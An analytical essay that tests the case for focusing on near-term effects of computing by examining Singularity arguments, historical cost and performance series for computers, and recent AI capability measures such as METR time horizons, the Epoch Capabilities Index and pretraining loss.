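# Extrapolating exponential trends in information technology: near-term effects and the distant Singularity

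## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Computers have become faster and cheaper at a roughly steady percentage rate for more than half a century. Economists, engineers and technology writers have often extended that trend to forecast what computers will do next. Some extended it by several decades and arrived at the Singularity, a supposed period in which machines improve themselves and drive progress faster than people can follow or foresee. Others looked only a few years ahead. The shorter forecast leads to the conclusion that the public should pay attention to how computers are affecting, or will soon affect, work, wealth and security, and should not let a far-off Singularity distract it from these effects.

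### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage in each period. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, then stays the same however large it becomes. If a typical chip has 1,000 transistors (the tiny switches that do a computer's arithmetic) and that number doubles every two years, or grows about 41% a year, a typical chip will have 32,000 transistors after ten years and five doublings, and just over a million after twenty years.

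On an ordinary chart of those 20 years, the curve stays close to the horizontal axis for the first decade, because the ten-year value of 32,000 is only about 3% of the final value. A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis by ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 500,000 to a million. The same numbers form a straight line, with the ten-year point halfway up. Forecasters like such charts because they can extend a straight line with a ruler. The line also has no bend that could be mistaken for the start of faster growth. On an ordinary chart, the point where an exponential seems to "take off" depends on how long a period the chart covers.

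Exponential growth can be slow. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Growth can also look exponential at first and then slow toward a ceiling, following an S-curve, or logistic curve. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, the next two and so on, the formula reaches infinity in year 16.

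Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people also use the name loosely for any steady exponential improvement in a technology. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number had been doubling every 12 months (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, *Race Against The Machine*, 2012). He revised the figure to 24 months in 1975, according to Slashdot, and many popular accounts settled on 18. Over ten years, 12-month doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, 18-month doublings by about 100, and 24-month doublings by 32. Even a 32-fold increase is hard to picture, as Conversable Economist's *Checkerboard Puzzle, Moore's Law, and Growth Prospects* (2013) remarked. At the time, industry experts expected the law to hold for at least another decade.

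### Three ideas of the Singularity

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His reasoning doesn't depend on a particular growth curve, only on machines reaching the threshold where they can keep designing better machines without human help.

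Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the Singularity and gave it its reputation for being unforeseeable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point at which "our models must be discarded" because greater-than-human minds have taken over from humans in driving progress. Vinge expected this within 30 years and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, an estimate based largely on the steady improvement of hardware. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that the term is an analogy with mathematics and physics and does not require anything to become infinite.

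The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees the Singularity as the steep part of a smooth curve. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil dated it to 2045. In his account, growth rates stay finite but the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He also wrote that information technology was reaching the "knee of the curve". This claim is weak because the point where an exponential curve seems to bend depends only on the scale of the chart.

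These ideas do not fit together well. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, pointed out that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict 2099 contradicts the strong forms of both Vinge's and Good's ideas. Vinge's version rules out such predictions, and in Good's the machines would speed up progress and break the trend. The difference affects what it means to call the Singularity distant. On Kurzweil's account, a reader can measure the distance along the chart, but on Good's the chart is a poor guide because the threshold could be close while every trend still looked ordinary.

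### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the argument for attending to the near term has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Computing improves exponentially.
2. Its effects on work, wealth and security grow with it.
3. Forecasters can predict the next few doublings with fair confidence.
4. The Singularity is remote, and both its date and its arrival are uncertain.
5. Therefore public attention belongs to near-term effects, those that are already visible or that people can expect within about ten years.

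Using the trend for ten years but declining to use it for 40 seems inconsistent, especially as Vinge and Kurzweil reached the Singularity by extending the same trend. The natural defense is that errors compound the further ahead one forecasts. Suppose a forecaster does not know whether computing doubles every 18 months or every 24. Ten years ahead, the forecast gain lies between 32-fold and 100-fold, a spread that a government or a company can plan around. Forty years ahead, it lies between a million-fold and a hundred-million-fold. This is a good reason to trust short extrapolations more than long ones, but it supports only half of the fourth premise. An uncertain date may turn out to be early as easily as late, and Vinge's window, which closes in 2030, now falls inside the near term.

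The second premise is vague because "grow with it" could describe several relationships. In his 2005 talk, Vinge described one that might prevent the Singularity, in which the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware would then add a fixed amount of usefulness, so exponential progress in chips would yield only steady progress in what they do for people. The history that Princeton CITP summarizes fits this at least loosely. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades, which according to the center's post was a big deal but left the nature of human existence fundamentally unchanged.

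The conclusion also needs a premise about values. Even if the Singularity is remote and uncertain, it might matter so much that it deserves attention now. A defender of the conclusion must therefore hold that attention is scarce, and that nearness and confidence should count for more than the size of the stakes. The near-term effects and the Singularity may also not be fully separate. Vinge listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs among the symptoms of an approaching Singularity, and expected predictions of "true technological unemployment" to come true on the way there. Someone who studies the effect of computers on employment may therefore be studying the early part of the same process.

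### The second half of the chessboard

The best-known popular version of the argument is in the 2011 e-book *Race Against the Machine* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It uses an old story in which the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The amount doubles at every step, but the emperor gets into trouble only in the second half of the board. The first 32 squares take about 4 billion grains, the crop of a large field. The 33rd square alone takes more than the first 32 combined, and the full board takes about 18 billion billion grains, a pile bigger than Mount Everest.

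Brynjolfsson and McAfee took the image from Kurzweil and credited him. Kurzweil had used it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as a step in his argument that machines would exceed human intelligence, whereas they applied it to jobs, skills and wages. The technology analyst George Gilder was also fond of the story in the late 1990s, according to O'Reilly, a publisher of computing books.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee started from a puzzle about the American recovery from recession. Unemployment had risen by more than 5.7 percentage points between May 2007 and October 2009. By 2010 spending on equipment and software was back at 95% of its peak, but companies were still not hiring. Some economists blamed weak demand, and others a long slowdown in innovation. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that innovation had sped up so much that it was leaving many workers behind. As evidence they cited *The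 New Division of Labor*, in which the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had named driving in traffic as a task that no one could automate. Google then built a driverless car. IBM's Watson had won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and machine translation had become good enough for business. The two men's remedies were also near-term. They proposed new ways of organizing firms and better education, so that people would race with machines instead of against them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines* described a similar time scale, with ideas passing from science fiction into everyday life in a few years rather than a lifetime.

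The book also dated the move into the second half of the chessboard to 2006, in a calculation quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2011). The count starts in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis made information technology a category of business investment. At 18 months per doubling, 32 doublings take 48 years. The calculation later appeared on a slide in a talk by McAfee and in *The Second Machine Age*.

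The authors conceded that the question was "impossible" to answer precisely, and the result does depend almost entirely on the inputs. With 24-month doublings, the crossing moves to 2022. With 18-month doublings and a start in 1965, the year of Moore's article, it falls in 2013. Moore's own two rates widen the range further:

| Starting year | 12-month doublings | 18-month doublings | 24-month doublings |
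|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1990 | 2006 | 2022 |
| 1965 | 1997 | 2013 | 2029 |

Kurzweil gave yet another answer. He counted about 32 doublings between the first working computers of the 1940s and the end of the 1990s, according to an extract on book excerptise. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write in a summary of their own book that computers were "thousands of times" more powerful than 30 years earlier, but doublings every 18 months would have made them about a million times more powerful. Either they used the phrase very loosely or they had a slower measure in mind, and a slower measure would push the crossing well past 2006.

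Better inputs would not justify the date, because nothing in computing corresponds to the middle of the chessboard. The story works because the emperor's debt outgrows his fixed stock of rice, and a count of doublings since 1958 includes no such limit. The image does correctly show that under steady doubling each step adds more than all the earlier growth combined, but this is as true on the fifth square as on the thirty-third.

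### November 2011

Two widely read American bloggers took up the image that November. Matthew Yglesias, in ThinkProgress' *The Back Half Of The Chessboard*, called it an extremely important insight and concluded that the changes of the next 20 years should dwarf those of 1991 to 2011. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in any 20 years, so only the absolute increase is larger in the later period, again by a factor of about a thousand. Yglesias's forecast follows if the effects of computing grow with its absolute amount, but if they grow with the number of doublings, as in Vinge's logarithmic rule, the next 20 years bring roughly as much change as the last 20.

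Kevin Drum of the magazine *Mother Jones* went further. He predicted that artificial intelligence would go from 10% of a human brain to 100%, and that it would "seem like it came from nowhere" (quoted in Frase, 2011, *The Perils of Extrapolation*). A tenfold gain takes a little over three doublings, or about five years at the 18-month rate, so the surprise is plausible if the 10% is right. But nobody knew what 10% of a brain was. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power, while others suspected that the gap might be as large as ten billion. At 18-month doublings, the first gap would take 15 years to close and the second 50. Vinge also expected the software to arrive only after the hardware had passed the human level by a wide margin. Drum later offered a date anyway. In a *Mother Jones* article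 quoted in *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology*, he pictured computers as smart as people by 2040. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had applied the image to wages, and Drum was moving it back toward Kurzweil's use of it.

In an October review, *The Machines and Us* (2011), Peter Frase, a writer on politics and economics, grouped the grains of rice with the "cutesy overriding metaphors" of popular social science. In November, Frase objected to both bloggers that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential.

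### What could settle it

Each part of the argument needs a different kind of evidence. Long series on the cost and performance of computing, and newer ones on the abilities of AI systems, can show whether improvement has been exponential. Curve fitting and tests of past forecasts can help establish how many doublings ahead anyone can predict, and the predictions of 2011 and 2012 are now old enough to check. Field data on employment, output, security and energy can show how far effects have kept pace with the technology. Economic models identify the conditions under which cheaper computing would speed up overall economic growth, which helps in estimating how large the effects would be and how remote a Singularity is. Experiments and surveys can test whether people underestimate exponential growth and whether worry about the distant future displaces worry about the present, both of which the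 call for attention assumes. How to weigh near, likely harms against vast, doubtful ones is an ethical question.

The premise that the Singularity is distant is the one whose standing has changed most since 2011. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's readers could take it for granted. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun that year. Anyone defending the near-term argument now has to argue that the Singularity is still distant.

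## Historical series: the cost and performance of computing

The claim that computing improves exponentially rests on long historical series of computing speed and the cost of a calculation. The longest, from Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), begins with pencil and paper and includes prices and performance for 253 devices, from the abacus and the mechanical adding machine to mainframes and personal computers.

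### A common unit for clerks and computers

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, measured computing power relative to calculation by hand. One unit is the power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. Some of the early evidence is anecdotal. In 1909 Burroughs, which made adding machines, reported that a clerk using one could do nine minutes' work in a minute and a half. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. Nordhaus warned that the figures for pre-1945 devices could contain large errors, since estimates of their performance differ by up to a factor of three.

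No single test suits every machine since then, so Nordhaus linked several together. The series uses addition speed up to the Second World War, then formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles, and finally suites of test programs that include chess and image recognition. Errors could build up at each link. As a check, a colleague had an ordinary personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct test, and 410 billion times by the linked index. The agreement is impressive, but the check covers only arithmetic, which is just part of what people buy computers to do.

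Between 1850 and 2006, computing power grew about two-trillion-fold and the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of this happened after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. Before then, productivity in computing rose by roughly 3% a year, much as it did in the rest of the economy.

Nordhaus's rates imply that the computing a dollar could buy doubled about every 18 months on average from 1945 to 2006. The pace varied greatly between decades, with a doubling time of more than three years in 1975–1985 and about 11 months in 1985–1995. A forecast that extended either decade's trend into the next would have been right that improvement would continue but badly wrong about its pace.

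The series also tracks the cost of calculation, whereas people buy whole computers. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Nordhaus's cost of computing fell about twice as fast as the US government's price index for personal computers. One reason is that disk drives, ports, software and assembly were getting cheaper more slowly than processors. In late 2005, these accounted for most of the price of an $809 Dell, whose Intel chip cost $218.

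### Six trends that sped up

A data series for one device ends when engineers stop improving it. Koh and Magee avoided this in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* by tracking functions rather than devices. Their 2006 data on information technology cover storing, transporting and transforming information, with one measure of technical performance and one of performance per dollar for each function. The storage series can run from punch cards through magnetic tape to magnetic and optical disks. Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to each of the six series on a logarithmic chart, which assumes exponential growth. They later applied the approach to energy technology.

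Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on the same six series, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They followed Koh and Magee in keeping only data points that set a new record. The straight-line method also assumes that a year's deviation from the trend is unrelated to deviations in neighboring years. The data met neither assumption, so Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible model, in which deviations could persist for a while and a shape parameter determined how the doubling time changed. The parameter is zero for exponential growth and negative for hyperbolic growth. At −0.1, the doubling time gets about 25 days shorter every year. The estimate was statistically significantly negative in all six series.

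They then compared four curves:

- a plain exponential
- the hyperbolic curve
- two exponentials joined at a date that the fitting procedure chose
- a "double exponential" proposed by Kurzweil, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially

Their scoring method rewarded a close fit and penalized extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve in four. They could not rank these three because the differences were too small, but they could firmly reject the plain exponential in every series.

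The three surviving curves lie close together over the historical period and diverge widely after it. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Nagy and colleagues calculated the dates and found the uncertainties too large for them to be meaningful. They also distinguished this mathematical singularity, a division by zero in a formula, from the technological singularity of Vinge and Kurzweil. Nothing in the formula represents machines that design better machines. Performance cannot become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend must break down before its date. Nagy and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that the trends could last.

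The joined exponentials describe a less dramatic history, in which one steady rate gives way to a faster one. Gray (1999) had already described the history this way in *What Next?*, his Turing Award lecture. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with early electronics and every year from 1985. Gray attributed the yearly doubling to annual improvements of 60% in hardware and 40% in software. Nagy and colleagues distrusted forecasts based on such models, because a model that allows two trends gives no reason to rule out a third. The trend did later change again, this time to slower growth.

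### What changed after 2004

For decades, as transistors shrank, their power use fell in proportion to their area. Chip makers could therefore fit more of them onto a chip and run them faster without producing more heat per square millimeter. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, soon stalled because faster chips would have overheated. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) pointed out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Kurzweil had used an industry roadmap in his 2005 book to project clock speeds to 2016, and that actual speeds fell far short.

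Transistor counts kept rising, but chipmakers now used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Additional cores speed up only the work that a program can divide among them. If a tenth of a job must run in sequence, no number of cores can make the job more than ten times faster.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. Improvement slowed around 2005 on tests of how quickly a processor finishes one task, but kept its earlier pace until about 2015 on tests of how many tasks it finishes in a given time.

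Graphics processing units (GPUs), specialized chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel, took over part of the work from general-purpose processors (CPUs). GPUs were designed for video and games, but from about 2010 researchers increasingly used them for machine learning. Coyle and Hampton calculated cost trends for GPUs and CPUs, then combined the trends under different assumptions about how fast GPUs had spread. They give their rates in base-10 logarithms, which are easy to mistake for small percentages, so the table below converts them to the number of years it took for the amount of computing a dollar buys to double.

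| Period | CPUs | GPUs | Combined, slow spread of GPUs | Combined, fast spread of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 | no data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 | 2.1 (from 2006) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2015–2022 | 21 | 3.7 | 16 | 3.6 |

The 21-year doubling time for recent CPUs somewhat overstates the slowdown. It averages four tests, and on one of them the cost of computing rose, perhaps because AI had increased demand for chips that do well on it. The other three tests together give a doubling time of about eight years. The sample is also weighted toward high-end servers, and its last years include the pandemic's chip shortages.

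Coyle and Hampton concluded that the fall in the cost of computing had slowed since the mid-2010s but not earlier. In their combined figures, however, the doubling time more than doubled around 2005 on either assumption, and hardly changed after 2015 if GPUs spread quickly. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, put the average fall in the cost of computing at 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, and judged that parallel computing, cloud services and better software had offset any slowdown in chips for many applications. The later estimates make such an offset hard to accept for hardware, though they leave out gains from software.

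They also weaken the case for treating Nagy and colleagues' result as a law. Doubling times had shrunk for a century in data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, but the doubling time for computing per dollar then lengthened.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

The total computing power a project uses equals its spending multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. This total can grow quickly even while chips improve slowly, as long as spending keeps rising.

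The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer rose 87% a year between 1993 and 2006, according to Nordhaus. His figures for ordinary computers show performance per dollar rising 86% a year from 1992 to 2002, so cheaper computing could account for nearly all the growth in the record speed. From 2007 to 2015 the record rose almost as fast, by 82% a year, but Coyle and Hampton's rates imply that performance per dollar improved by only 23% a year for CPUs and 39% for GPUs over roughly the same period. Larger and more expensive machines are the obvious explanation for the remaining growth of 30% or more a year. The comparison is rough because the tests and the machines differ, but it suggests that an exponential trend can continue at nearly the same rate while its cause changes.

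The same arithmetic applies to training AI models, in which a model learns from data. Coyle and Hampton reported in 2023 that training required increasing computing power, and that the increase was accelerating for recent large models. If a developer doubles the computing power of its largest training run every year, that power grows about a thousandfold in ten years. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every 3.7 years, as it did for GPUs from 2015 to 2022, it grows only six- to sevenfold over the same period, so spending per run must grow about 157-fold. A run that cost $100 million would then cost nearly $16 billion after ten years and about $2.5 trillion after twenty.

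Spending on training can grow faster than a company's income for a while if investors are willing to fund it, but it cannot grow faster than the whole economy forever. Once it stops doing so, growth in computing power for training slows toward the rate at which chips improve. Training methods have also been getting more efficient, which could stretch a fixed budget, but that is a separate trend with its own uncertainties. Extrapolating computing power for training therefore depends partly on forecasting how much investors will spend.

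Improving chips also costs money. Nagy and colleagues cited the investor Steve Jurvetson's observation that the price of a chip factory was doubling every three years. Research spending on integrated circuits rose from $125 million in 1965 to $28 billion in 2004, according to Magee's *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation* (2008). But spending does not produce progress at a fixed rate. Over the same period, research spending on drugs rose from $150 million to $51 billion, yet by Magee's measure drugs improved by less than 1% a year, while chips improved by 35% a year.

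### Memory and the price of a phone

Consumer trends can slow or reverse, as they have for memory and hard drives. For 20 years, the capacity of new main-memory chips (DRAM) quadrupled every three years. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Hard drives got cheaper for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories. Prices rose and then stayed fairly flat. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, some companies that had built the expected decline into their own prices struggled to provide their services.

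In 2026, AI data centers bought so much memory that it became scarce, and phones and computers became more expensive. Phone prices alone don't show whether a calculation became more expensive, because they don't account for what the phone can do. But for households that needed a cheap phone, the familiar decline in prices had reversed because of the same spending that was expanding computing power for AI. A forecast of consumer prices that extended the old decline by only a year or two would have missed this reversal.

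### Which technologies get a series

The best-known series may be a biased sample, because people seldom compile a century of data on a technology that failed to improve. The best check is to look at many technologies. Magee counted more than 40 long-term cases of roughly exponential improvement, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year. Basnet and Magee's *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes similar results for 73 performance measures in 28 fields, with widely varying rates. Exponential improvement seems to be common, and computing stands out for its speed. Moore could see a tenfold change in three and a half years, while the same change in batteries or turbines would have taken about 40 years.

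This answers only part of the objection. Only technologies that survive for decades can supply a long series, so abandoned ones drop out. Including only new records adds another bias, because such a series can never show a setback. The Thai floods would appear in it as a gap between points, not as a rise in prices.

The choice of measure also matters. Clock speed was a standard sign of progress until it stalled, and Kurzweil tends to emphasize computations per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber thought this reasonable, since most users care about what their money buys and not about the details of a processor. But in Coyle and Hampton's figures for 2015–2022, the doubling time for computations per dollar ranges from under four years to more than 20, depending on the chip. Both figures are honest measurements, so a writer can make progress look more dramatic by choosing the GPU.

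### Why the trend held and what it was worth

Moore's law is often explained as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which chip makers treated the forecast as a schedule and worked to meet it. Magee objected that computing had already improved by seven orders of magnitude before Moore wrote, and that dozens of other technologies improved exponentially without such a forecast. Magee also asked whether a bold forecast for batteries in 1965 would have produced an electric-car battery that fits in the hand. These points show that exponential progress does not require a prophecy, but they do not rule out that shared targets helped chip makers keep to a particular pace.

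Magee argued that engineers build on what they already have, so each period's improvement is proportional to the level already reached and growth is exponential. This doesn't explain why some technologies improve faster than others, which Magee presented as the main open question. Magee suggested that technologies have more room to improve if they get better as they get smaller, as transistors do. Wind turbines, by contrast, improve as they get larger, and there is a practical limit to their size. How easily engineers can divide a technology into parts and test them separately may also matter. Competition affects prices too. In Britain, the cost of renting computing power over the internet fell fastest around late 2013, when new suppliers entered the market.

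The series are even less informative about value. Nordhaus estimated that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States rose about a trillionfold between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005, but workers' living standards rose far less. As calculations get cheaper, people use them for less valuable purposes, so the benefit of an additional one falls along with its price. Computers were also a small part of the economy for most of that time. Together with software and office equipment, they made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so the same rate of improvement contributed far more to living standards at the end of the century than at its middle. Coyle and Hampton argued that by the 2020s computing power no longer held productivity back, and that firms lacked the skills and organization to use what they could already buy.

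## Recent series: measures of AI capability since 2019

The hardware series measure how much calculation a dollar buys, but a model's abilities also depend on how its developers use that calculation. Three newer series measure ability more directly. METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score, and pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. By late 2026, some but not all of these series showed a recent speedup in AI progress.

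### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR began with about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted many of them, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. It estimated times for the remaining tasks. AI models then attempted the same tasks.

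A model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply P falls as t increases. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If β were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 20% of tasks four times as long.

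METR then plotted the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic chart, the points for 2019 to 2025 lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. The earliest model plotted, OpenAI's GPT-2, had a horizon on the order of a second.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times under both versions, with 95% intervals where METR reported them. The last column shows the newer doubling times as growth per year.

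| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row combines new estimates with old ones for the earliest models, which METR did not test again. The trend is faster in recent years under either suite, but the new tasks made it look faster still. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

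The choice of starting year matters even for short forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. A working month of 167 hours is about five doublings away. At the three rates for Time Horizon 1.1, a model would reach it in mid-2028, September 2027 or February 2027. Under the near-term argument, five doublings is well within the predictable range, but these dates differ by almost a year and a half, even before allowing for error in the 320-minute starting point.

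The error in METR's time-horizon estimates is large. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes on the new task suite and from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old one. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Its first estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. Long tasks are also the least well measured, as METR had human times for only five of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

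METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's time horizon. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, all the horizons double but the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious because it would change the growth rate. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

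METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026, adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. METR's earlier suite was mostly made up of such tasks.

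### What a time horizon does not mean

As a METR researcher who worked on the original paper explained, a five-hour horizon means that a model can replace five hours of human labor with a 50% success rate, not that it can work alone for five hours, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, so an employer can't hand over every task shorter than five hours. METR's data cannot show how long a task a model can complete that reliably. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks, because METR derives it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon.

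The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The software trend therefore cannot show how AI's effect on work in general is changing.

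Doubling a model's time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can do. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people longer to fix. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret, because the tasks in METR's suite were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. The suite could not test whether a model with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback along the way.

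Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A fixed 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 22 months at the 131-day rate. Naam argued that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. The comparison tests the METR trend only indirectly, since it converts ECI scores into time horizons, but it gives strong reason not to treat benchmark horizons as measures of what AI can do in actual jobs.

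### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is useful only briefly, because once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores stop rising and researchers move to a harder test. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one series, much as Nordhaus linked different tests of computers.

The method comes from educational testing. It assumes that each model has a single ability, C, which nobody can observe directly. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score then depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

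score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one two units above should score 88%. Epoch AI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the known scores at once. It can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

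The formula fits the scores equally well if the scale is stretched or shifted, so Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A larger assumption is that one number can represent a model's ability. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at reading images gets an intermediate score that depends on which benchmarks are included.

The best ECI score at each date rose about twice as fast after mid-to-late 2024 as before. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI noted that developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so the cause is hard to isolate. Epoch AI found the acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to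 submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on work under such tight limits.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once. OpenAI's models set the record for a while after the first change, and Anthropic's after the second, so a reader who followed only the headlines might have counted two accelerations of the whole field. The blogger's explanation is that Anthropic benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning. The competing explanation, that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, would have very different consequences for growth.

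### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0 for 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 1.39 for 25%. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. Lower is better because it means that the model gave more probability to the tokens that actually came next.

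On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased one, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers this loss the most basic measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

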